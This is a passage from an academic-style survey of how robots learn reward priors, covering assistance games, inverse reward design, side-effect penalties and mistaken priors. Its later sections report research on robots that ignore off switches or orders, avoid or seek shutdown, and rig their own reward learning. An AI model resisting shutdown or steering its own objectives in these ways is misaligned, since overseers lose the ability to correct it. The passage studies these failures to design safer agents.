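| 10, vases mattered in 9 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 100, vases mattered in 99 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are exact because evidence that cannot change a decision has no value for it, however much it changes the belief. After 99 homes out of 100, an unreliable "no, they don't matter" only lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.93, so the robot still goes round.

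A better prior usually makes questions less valuable, but not always. A truthful answer is worth the most, 0.67, when p is 2/3 and the robot has no reason to prefer either route. Experience that moved p from 0.5 to 2/3 would therefore make asking more valuable.

To plan for such evidence, the robot can treat the reward as a hidden part of the state. Researchers call this kind of problem a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). If θ stands for the unknown details of the reward, and b is the robot's belief about θ, the best achievable value is

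V(s, b) = max over a of { Σ b(θ) r(s, a; θ) + γ E[V(s′, b′)] }

The first term is the mean reward for the next action. The second is the expected value of being in the next state s′ with the updated belief b′. If b′ always equals b, planning with this formula is the same as planning for the mean reward. If evidence can change the belief, the second term also raises the value of actions that produce useful evidence or leave the robot free to use it later.

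Waiting is one such action. If the person will be back in one time step with a truthful answer, the inexperienced robot can get a reward of 0.5 now or an expected reward of 1 after the delay, so it should wait if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. If it used only the mean-reward calculation, it would go through the vase without waiting.

Several methods apply the same reasoning to questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) assigns each question a burden, such as the time the person needs to answer it, and derives a rule for stopping when no question is worth its burden. It also compares two ways of choosing pairs of paths and asking which one a person prefers. An older method often produced pairs that people could hardly tell apart, so their answers were almost random and contained little information. Choosing pairs by expected information gave easier questions and faster learning. *Active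 Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) estimates how much each possible question would improve the robot's return, and asks the best one only if the estimated improvement exceeds a threshold.

The prior also affects which question to ask. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds a prior from a person's initial teaching. Features of the reward that the teaching hardly covered remain uncertain, so the robot asks about those and explains to the person what to look at. In simulation, this prior beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the prior and the explanations each improved the inferred reward, and they worked better together. This prior comes from the current task, but a prior from earlier tasks could direct questions in the same way.

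### Assistance games

In the calculations so far, the person is a source of evidence and has no plans of their own. An *assistance game* treats the person as a second player who also wants the robot to learn. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition, building on earlier models in which the robot helps with a hidden goal. The game has these parts:

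- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule giving the probability of each next state after both players act
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, the person's action a_H and the robot's action a_R
- a distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the first state and the reward parameters
- a discount factor γ

At the start, s₀ and θ are drawn from P₀, and only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward, so the robot never has a goal of its own that could compete with the person's. It needs no separate bonus for learning, because learning θ helps it earn the shared reward.

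Both players know the reward prior, which is part of P₀, and this simplifies the mathematics. In a general cooperative game with private information, each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. Here only θ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a POMDP for a single decision-maker, with one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. They also show that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot can store its posterior over θ instead of the whole history. The reduced problem can still be very hard to solve.

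Their office-supplies example shows why a person might not want to give an ordinary demonstration. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends. The robot will learn nothing more before the game ends, so it acts on the mean of θ. If all values of θ were equally likely at the start and the robot had no other evidence, it would make 50 of each.

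Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to act this way would conclude that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and make 90 staples, bringing the total to 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02 points, but the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, which raises the total to 51. Under the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that demonstrators do what is best for the task itself, which rules out this sort of teaching.

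The person can teach the robot only if they know how it will interpret each action, which depends on its prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the usual assumption that both players know P₀, and points out that the change in the robot's belief depends on the person's whole policy as well as on the action it sees. For example, one staple and one paperclip are evidence of near indifference only if someone with a strong preference would have done something else. Assuming that the person knows P₀ seems demanding when the prior was learned from earlier tasks, because someone with a new robot at home is unlikely to know what it learned in previous homes.

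*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how a person and an assistant might learn a good plan over many rounds, instead of assuming they start with one. In each round the person has a preference that the assistant cannot see. The assistant observes both players' actions and the reward, but only the person can work out what another action would have earned. The paper measures their joint success by *assistance regret* and proves fundamental limits to learning the best assistance in an adaptive setting.

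Most early experiments used tiny games with about ten or fewer possible rewards, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant for a game with about 10^400.

### Planning for the worst case

Sometimes the agent has nobody to ask, and a mistake could be too serious to accept even if the average outcome looks good. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which the designer never thought of. They propose treating the written reward, called the *proxy*, as evidence about the true reward rather than its definition.

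They write the reward of a path as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain. If w* stands for the true weights, the probability that the designer writes the proxy weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The list φ̃ contains the average feature totals that a robot following the proxy collects in the training environment. A proxy is therefore more probable the better the behaviour it produces there, according to the true reward. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

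P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the exponential term over every proxy the designer could have written. Computing it exactly would mean planning for every one of those proxies, so they approximate it. One version uses a random sample of proxies. Another uses the maximum-entropy formula, which amounts to pretending that the robot has seen β demonstrations of its own behaviour in training.

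The training environment contains no lava, so φ̃ is the same whatever weight lava has, and so is the probability of the proxy. The posterior for the lava weight is just the prior. If that prior is symmetric around zero, the mean reward for lava is zero, and a robot that plans for the mean may drive straight through it. To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior and choose the path ξ that does best under the least favourable of them:

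ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over i of w_i · φ(ξ)

A more cautious version takes the minimum reward separately at every step, so a different sample of the weights can be the worst on each square. This version was considerably more robust in an initial comparison, because the other version needs a single sample that gives low reward to every dangerous terrain.

In the main experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the easier conditions, the robot could recognise lava as a separate terrain. In the harder ones, it received only 50 numbers for each square, with no label for lava. The proxy reward in these harder conditions was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed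 in training began to disagree, because it went to a target that both sensors identified. All the methods did worse when the designer first used a classifier to sort squares into the three known terrains, because the classifier could easily mistake at least one lava square for the target.

Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point. In the vase example, the long way round counts as 0 and the shortcut is worth −1 at worst, so the cautious robot goes round. If the shortcut counts as 0 instead, the long way round is worth 1 if vases matter and −2 if they don't. The cautious robot then takes the shortcut to avoid the −2, even though the preferences are the same. Planning for the mean doesn't have this problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the best was the average feature totals from training. They suspect it worked best because the test maps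 were similar to the training maps, and that other situations may need a different reference point.

Another weakness matters especially for a learned prior. The worst case depends on which rewards are in the sample, and hardly at all on how probable they are. If vases matter in only 2% of homes, a sample of 10 rewards has an 18% chance of including one that penalises broken vases, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. The robot may ignore most of what it learned in earlier homes, and its caution depends on the sample size. Improving the prior would often be better. If unfamiliar terrain had usually turned out to be harmful in earlier tasks, the mean reward for lava would already be negative.

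The method also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit their robot would stay away from an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest using the posterior to ask the designer questions. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions with cautious planning. The robot works through groups of 12 × 12 grids, asks which of several reward functions works best in each grid, and uses its posterior from one group as the prior for the next. With ten grids in a group, it identified the true reward after one question, answered once for each grid. With five grids, it needed three to six questions. An earlier method using only one grid came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward.

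In these tests, caution reduced the variance of the return but greatly lowered its average while the robot was still uncertain about the reward. This loss disappeared only when the robot knew the reward well enough for an ordinary planner to be optimal too. A program that knew the true reward answered the questions in place of a person, and Liampas notes that real people would find it hard to judge a reward function from its weights.

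### Caution without a learned prior

A robot may not need to know which objects people care about to leave them alone. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a *delayed specification assistance game*, in which the robot learns nothing about the true reward until the person reveals all of it at some later time. Until then, the robot should try to reach states from which it could do well under many different rewards. Breaking a vase would rule out a high return under every reward that involves the vase, so the robot has a reason to leave it intact.

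Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn this idea into an extra reward. The robot imagines that after the current task it will get another one in the same environment, and all possible goal states are equally likely. The extra reward in state s is

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) V*_i(s)

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, and V*_i(s) is the best value the robot could get on that task starting from s. This value is 1 if the robot is already at the goal, shrinks with the number of steps it needs, and is 0 if the robot can no longer get there. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. β sets how much future tasks count.

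Suppose there are ten possible future tasks, each worth 0.9 from the present state, and two of them need the vase. Breaking the vase lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.72. If the shortcut saves 2 points and the current task is about to end, the robot goes around the vase when β is above about 11, even with no information about whether anyone likes it.

This extra reward can also make the robot interfere with other people. If someone is about to eat a dish of sushi, future tasks involving the sushi will soon be impossible, so the robot has a reason to take the dish away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the robot with an imaginary one that has followed a default policy from the start, such as doing nothing. The real robot gets no extra reward for keeping a task possible if the task would have become impossible under the default policy. They prove that this removes the incentive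 to interfere when the outcome of every action is certain.

They tested the method in small grid worlds. In the sushi world, the mistake was interfering with the dish. In the others, the mistakes were breaking a vase or pushing boxes where the robot could not retrieve them. The table gives the average number of mistakes per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and two coins |
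|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second method failed in the last two worlds because the task itself made it impossible to return to the start. Once the robot lost that reward, it had no reason to avoid further damage. The perfect scores in the last row came from exact calculations, which ran out of memory in a world with three boxes. A neural network that approximated the values could handle this world, but it still made about one mistake per episode, compared with three when there was no extra reward.

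*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses random reward functions in place of future goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an action a according to how much it changes the robot's ability to collect each of these random rewards, compared with doing nothing (∅):

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Q_i is the best expected return under random reward i after the given action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The division corrects for the arbitrary scale of each random reward. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, since a robot that prevents people from switching it off gains the ability to pursue almost anything. The true reward doesn't have to be among the random ones. Five random rewards were enough in the small test worlds, which suggests that damage tends to affect many goals at once. But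 a version that learned without a model of its environment failed a test in which it should have let itself be switched off.

The two groups disagree about what "doing nothing" should mean. AUP compares each action with doing nothing from the present moment. Krakovna and colleagues object that a robot might open a door on its way out, after which the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing would also leave the vase broken, so the robot has no reason to close the door. They instead compare with what would have happened if the robot had never acted at all. But Turner and colleagues point out that this could lead a robot to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase would have been lost anyway. Both objections seem to me to describe the incentives correctly, and neither comparison avoids both problems.

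*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The only auxiliary reward came from a neural network that compressed views of the game into a single number. In the task with the most unpredictable cells, AUP caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned 111% as much reward. In another task, it reduced side effects by only a quarter. In a third task, it reduced them by 37% but earned less reward. Unexpectedly, using four or eight auxiliary rewards did not bring the improvement seen in the small worlds.

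These experiments are good evidence that an agent can be careful without a learned prior. A uniform prior is also unaffected by unrepresentative earlier homes. However, it gives the robot no way to tell a vase that matters from a plastic one, so the robot takes the long way round both. A learned prior can avoid the unnecessary detour where earlier tasks were informative. Krakovna and colleagues suggest combining the two, either by learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback or by using their extra reward as a prior for a learned reward.

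### Thompson sampling with a learned prior

Planning for all possible future evidence usually takes too much computation. *Thompson sampling* is an alternative that takes less, for an agent that faces the same task many times. The agent draws one candidate from the posterior, acts as if that candidate were true, updates the posterior with the result, and draws again. With a prior of 0.83, the robot would have about a one-in-six chance of taking the shortcut on its first trip.

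Choosing at random makes sense only if the robot finds out how well it did. If nobody reacts to the broken vase, the robot learns nothing and scores an average of 0.08 points less per trip than if it always went round. If someone does react, one experiment loses 0.5 points on average, but knowing the answer gains 0.33 points on every later trip, so two later trips more than make up the loss. Asking would still be a better way to find out.

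Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, prove guarantees for Thompson sampling when the agent has to learn its prior from earlier tasks. Their agent observes its reward after every action, unlike an agent that has to infer the reward from demonstrations. The prior is also over optimal value functions, and not over rewards. For each step h of task k, they assume that the best achievable return is a weighted sum of known features, with weights drawn from a shared normal distribution:

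θ_h^(k) ~ N(θ*_h, Σ*_h)

A value function depends on both the reward and how the environment works. A robot that learned a prior over value functions on dry floors therefore could not reuse it unchanged on waxed floors, even if people wanted the same things.

The algorithm handles the first tasks without a learned prior. It then estimates the weights for each past task, averages them to get the prior mean, and uses this mean for Thompson sampling in the next task. A second version also estimates the spread of the weights, Σ*. An estimate from few tasks can be too narrow, which would make the agent explore too little. This version therefore adds a fixed amount to the estimate.

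Zhou and colleagues measure *meta-regret*, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true prior from the start. Suppose there are K tasks, each with N episodes of H steps, and S states and A actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Method | Bound on meta-regret |
|---|---|
| No learned prior | H³ S^(3/2) √(AN) K |
| Learned mean, known spread | H⁴ S^(3/2) √(ANK) |
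| Learned mean and spread | H⁴ S^(3/2) √(AN³K) |

With a learned prior, the bound on total loss grows with the square root of the number of tasks, K, rather than in proportion to K, so the loss per task shrinks towards zero. Learning the prior's mean gives a better bound once K exceeds about H². If the agent also has to learn the spread, it needs about H²N² tasks, which can be very large.

They tested the second version on simulated customers who each received five product recommendations per episode for 200 episodes, so H² is 25 and H²N² is a million. The simulation had at most a few hundred customers, yet the algorithm soon did about as well as the agent given the prior. After 200 customers, the method without a learned prior had 32% more regret. The learned prior therefore helped much earlier than the bound suggests, at least for customers whose tastes all came from one distribution.

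## What theory says about a mistaken prior

A robot that learned its prior in earlier homes can be wrong about the next one in three ways. It may give the true reward a low probability, give it a probability of zero, or misjudge how people with a given reward behave. More evidence will usually raise a low probability, but it can't raise a probability of zero, and it can make the robot's beliefs worse if the robot misjudges behaviour.

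### When the true reward is merely unlikely

Suppose vases mattered in 99 of 100 earlier homes, and the box-carrying robot now enters a home where they don't. It starts with odds of 50 to 1 that vases matter. People who don't care about vases are seven times as likely to take the shortcut as people who do (70% against 10%), so each time the robot sees the person take it, the odds are divided by 7. Once the odds fall below 2 to 1, the robot does better to take the shortcut itself.

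| Earlier homes where vases mattered | Odds at the start | After one shortcut | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 99 of 100 | 50 | 7.1 | 1.02 | 0.15 |
| 999 of 1,000 | 500 | 71 | 10 | 1.5 |

The number of demonstrations the robot needs grows with the logarithm of the odds, so ten times as much misleading experience means it needs only about one more. The robot may need more demonstrations than the table suggests, because someone who doesn't care about vases still walks round them 30% of the time, and each detour multiplies the odds by 3. After two shortcuts and a detour, the odds would be about 3, and the robot would still go the long way round.

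A small but non-zero prior probability on the truth is known as a "grain of truth". Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, point out that it is enough when the agent has a very long time to learn, but that it guarantees little in short tasks, where a learned prior is most useful. They bound the damage for an agent that observes its rewards and uses Thompson sampling. Compared with the same agent using the right prior, it loses on average at most

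2H²εB

Here H is the number of steps in a task and B is the largest possible gap between the best and worst action. The distance ε between the two priors is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If vases matter in 97% of homes and the robot's prior is 98%, ε is 0.01, and over ten steps the bound is 2B. No agent can lose more than HB, or 10B here, so the bound is useless once ε reaches 0.05. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is within a constant factor of the bound, so nobody can improve it much without further assumptions.

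If an algorithm bases each choice on n samples from its posterior, the bound is n times as large. This fits the earlier finding that an agent planning for the worst of 100 sampled rewards can overreact to a reward with a 2% probability.

Reducing ε takes a lot of experience. When rewards follow normal distributions, the number of earlier tasks that guarantees a given ε grows with 1/ε² and with the fourth power of the number of actions. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues with six actions and ten steps per task, an agent that learned the prior's mean and correlations from 5,000 exploratory tasks did about as well as an agent with the true prior. An agent that learned only the mean levelled off at a much lower performance.

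### When the prior rules the true reward out

If the robot is completely certain that vases matter, the odds are infinite, and dividing them by 7 changes nothing. The robot will always take the long way round. Such a prior can arise by accident, either when empirical Bayes learns it from ten homes or when an engineer leaves out a feature.

The robot can protect itself against a mistaken prior by allowing some chance that the prior is wrong. Suppose it allows a 5% chance that its experience is irrelevant to this home, in which case vases matter with probability 0.5. Its overall probability that vases matter is then 0.975, or odds of 39 to 1, so two shortcuts are again enough to change its mind. In an ordinary home this doubt doesn't change the robot's behavior, because it goes round the vase at 0.975 just as it does at 1. Choi and Kim's prior similarly sets aside some probability for rewards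 that the robot hasn't met before.

This works only for rewards that the robot can represent. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied robots with the wrong list of features. In their model, the person knows the reward but sometimes orders a poor action, and the robot decides at each step whether to obey. If the robot's own model is correct, acting on its posterior mean does at least as well on average as always obeying, and better if the person makes mistakes. But a robot that acts this way will never carry out an order that isn't the best action under any reward it considers. If the rewards it considers cover only walking time, it treats an order to go round a vase as a mistake and walks straight on, no matter how often the person repeats the order.

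In simulations, robots whose models lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the true model, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is far better than including too few.

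The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulation. For each order separately, it finds the reward that makes the order most probable and checks whether the order is the best action under that reward. If the check fails too often, the robot probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. In the simulation, the test helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others. However, the test relies on the robot ignoring its prior. A robot that uses a strong prior may reject a sensible first order even when its list of features is complete, so disagreement is much weaker evidence of a missing feature.

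Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which corrections have no effect. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers this action whatever θ is. When θ is 1, the action is really worth −50. The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, which makes the average result negative whatever the person does.

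An off switch doesn't help if the robot can ignore it. Switching off is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it carries on whatever θ is, even though it is uncertain about θ and has the correct prior over it. Carey adds that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. A robot that is certain vases don't matter, and uncertain only about where the boxes should go, has no reason to heed a warning about a vase.

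The natural remedy is to make the robot obey the switch regardless of its beliefs. In the same game, this raises the average reward to 0.9, because the person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys. However, a robot that knows about the switch may avoid situations in which the person can use it. Carey shows that a large reward for switching off makes even a correctly programmed robot switch itself off. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned works only if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward. Carey also found that a robot whose model confuses two actions can predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the trial-period test, and then keep performing the wrong action.

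Later work gives more precise conditions for obedience. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game follows shutdown requests if, among other things, the person never makes an unnecessary request and the agent knows what the person has observed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recalls that an agent that can get the person's information elsewhere may prefer to disable its off switch, get that information and only then decide. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses separate safety rewards, which always take priority, instead of relying on the task reward, so an error in the prior over tasks should matter less for obedience. This seems the more promising reply to Carey, although someone still has to specify the safety rewards correctly.

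### When the robot misjudges how people act

Suppose the straight path in the new home is narrow, so that even people who don't care about vases go round them 80% of the time. The robot still assumes 30%. Ten typical paths contain eight detours, which each multiply the odds in favour of the wrong reward by 3, and two shortcuts, which each divide them by 7. If the robot started with even odds, they would now be 134 to 1. Ten more paths would raise them to about 18,000 to 1. The true reward had a prior probability of 50%, so a broader prior would not have helped.

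Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot in their model ignores its prior, misjudging how reliable the person is doesn't change how it acts, because the mistake only rescales the reward it infers. The same mistake can change the actions of a robot that uses a prior, because the person's reliability determines how much weight each order should get relative to the prior.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly how far a demonstrator can depart from each of the standard models before the robot draws false conclusions about the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very mild departure can cause a very large error. This is partly because behaviour doesn't reveal the size of reward terms that cancel along a path. An inferred reward can therefore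 contain huge terms of this kind, which stop cancelling if the robot had the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of what each action does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the standard models are not robust to either mistake. These are worst-case results, and a prior against very large rewards would presumably limit the damage.

The robot could try to learn how people act at the same time as it learns what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't teach it both. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. The robot can observe only the resulting policy, p(R). If someone always walks round vases, all of these explanations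 fit:

- The person plans well and wants to keep vases intact.
- The person always picks the worst action for their goals and wants to break vases.
- The person wants nothing and walks round vases regardless.
- The person cares only about immediate reward and gets a reward of 1 for each step they actually take.

In fact, any reward fits any behaviour if the robot is free to choose the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the would-be vandal who never manages to break anything, even though most people would find that explanation far-fetched. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Changing (p, R) into (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed explanation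 is about as simple as the true one. The last two explanations in the list are among the simplest of all because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour.

They also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than these, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. They don't prove this, and their results on simplicity depend on a reasonable choice of programming language. But the reversed explanation is a serious problem even without the conjecture, because a robot that adopted it would try to do the opposite of what the person wants.

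The argument still applies to data from many tasks if the data consists only of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the robot knows the person's whole policy, so further demonstrations add no information. For example, a hundred homes of careful planners who like vases would produce the same paths as a hundred homes of perfectly bad planners who hate them, so the relative probability of these two hypotheses would stay the same as in the hyperprior.

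To get further, the robot needs another source for the rewards in some earlier tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues, for instance, use training tasks with known rewards. The robot could also watch people play a game for points, learn how they plan, and use this to infer what they want at home. But someone would have to assume that the players want points and that they plan the same way at home. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and think people must share many of them, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

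The maximum-entropy and softmax models already contain a normative assumption, since they assign zero probability to perfectly bad planners. This assumption is sensible for people carrying boxes, but if it were false, no number of ordinary demonstrations would show it.

### Learning that the agent can steer

A robot that uses Bayes' rule to learn about a fixed reward can't expect to shift its beliefs in a direction it prefers. If its prior probability that vases matter is 0.83, watching the person once has a 0.8 chance of raising it to 0.94 and a 0.2 chance of lowering it to 0.42, so the average is still 0.83. But if the robot treats an answer as the definition of the reward and not as evidence about it, it can influence the result by choosing to ask someone who will give the answer it prefers.

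*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal the parent suggests. The child can earn 10 points as a banker if banking is the goal, but only 1 as a doctor if medicine is the goal. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. To get the easier goal, the child will ask the mother even if it loses an extra point by doing so whichever goal is right, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

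They call a learning process *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn doesn't depend on its policy. A stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, requires the reward to depend only on facts about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here h is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over all possible environments μ. The agent's actions can help it learn which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward is correct there. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss under every possible reward.

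An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Whatever it chooses, it has a one-half probability of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

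To prevent steering, Armstrong and colleagues have the agent pursue the reward it would have learned under a fixed default policy. They tested this in a small grid world where agents lost 0.1 points per step. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer defined the true reward. The agents knew the probabilities of the parents' answers in advance.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent: reward it expected | Ordinary agent: true reward | Agent using the default policy |
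|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer independent and equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent wasted time walking to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. When both parents would have said "doctor", it avoided them and went for the banker's money, because not asking left it half committed to the easier goal. In the last case, it asked the father because he was closer.

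The remedy requires a lot of work in advance, because designers have to define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable.

### A prior that only the robot knows

Someone with a new robot probably doesn't know its prior, although assistance games normally assume they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an optimal pair of policies as the best the person and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the game, and warn that a real system would have to handle coordination failures.

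*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which the person can't correct the robot's prior at all. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks beside the existing stack. Shape B needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. The person goes first. The robot assumes that they ignore its presence, so someone who wants A always places the block beside the stack, while someone who wants B does so half the time. If b is the robot's prior probability for A, seeing a block beside the stack raises it to

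b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b at 0.2, the result is only 0.33. The robot still expects B, so it puts its own block on top and completes B, the wrong shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot concludes that they want B and places its block beside the stack, which also completes B. The same thing happens whenever b is below 1/3. The formula already assumes a perfectly rational person, so assuming a more rational one wouldn't help.

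The proposed solution is a *pragmatic* robot that assumes the person chooses their action partly to inform it. Someone who wants B can show it by starting on top, so the robot concludes that a person who places a block beside the stack wants A. If people are perfectly rational, this works for any prior strictly between 0 and 1. It also makes a shared prior less necessary, at least in this game, because the best signals are the same for every such prior.

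Real people may not signal so carefully. If b is 0.01 and the robot is as random as in the paper's main plots, someone who wants B gains only about 0.017 points, out of a possible 2, by starting on top. The robot's conclusion is justified only if such people start on top about 99% of the time.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) raises a more general objection. It proves that in any game with a shared reward, a literal robot, which takes actions at face value, does better with a person who teaches than a pragmatic robot does with a person who doesn't. In the block game, suppose 20% of people want A and the robot's prior is correct. The literal robot builds the wrong shape 20% of the time. The pragmatic robot makes no mistakes with people who signal perfectly, but with people who ignore it, it fails whenever someone who wants B starts beside the stack, which is 40% of the time. *Corrigible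 Assistance in One Round* replies that the pragmatic robot at least responds to what the person does. This helps someone who has learned the signals more than someone with a new robot.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, offer a way to stay safe when the truth has a low prior probability. Their agent assigns probabilities to world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, then picks the policy with the best worst case among them. Unlike planning for the worst case in a random sample, this method takes account of how probable each model is. If vases matter with probability 0.02, the agent ignores that possibility at β = 0.95 but considers it at β = 0.99.

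Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so the agent can hand control to a mentor, such as a person. It estimates how well the mentor would do using one world-model and one model of the mentor, both sampled from its beliefs. It hands over control if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

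Their main safety result covers any event E, within broad limits on how hard it is to detect, that has not happened before. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model, and c relates w to the prior probability of a model that is identical except that all rewards stop forever once E happens. Until E happens, both models fit the observations equally well, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps treating E as a possible disaster. Nobody has to tell the agent that E is bad, or even describe E. For example, if the mentor never breaks a vase, the agent probably won't either.

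The worse the prior, the closer β must be to 1 to keep this guarantee. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, β has to be 0.99995 to make the bound 95%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first, so that evidence raises the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. The method requires a non-zero prior probability for both the true world-model and the mentor's policy, so it doesn't help an agent whose prior rules out either one. The agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models, and the results about matching the mentor hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes.

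## Simulation experiments on adapting a learned starting point

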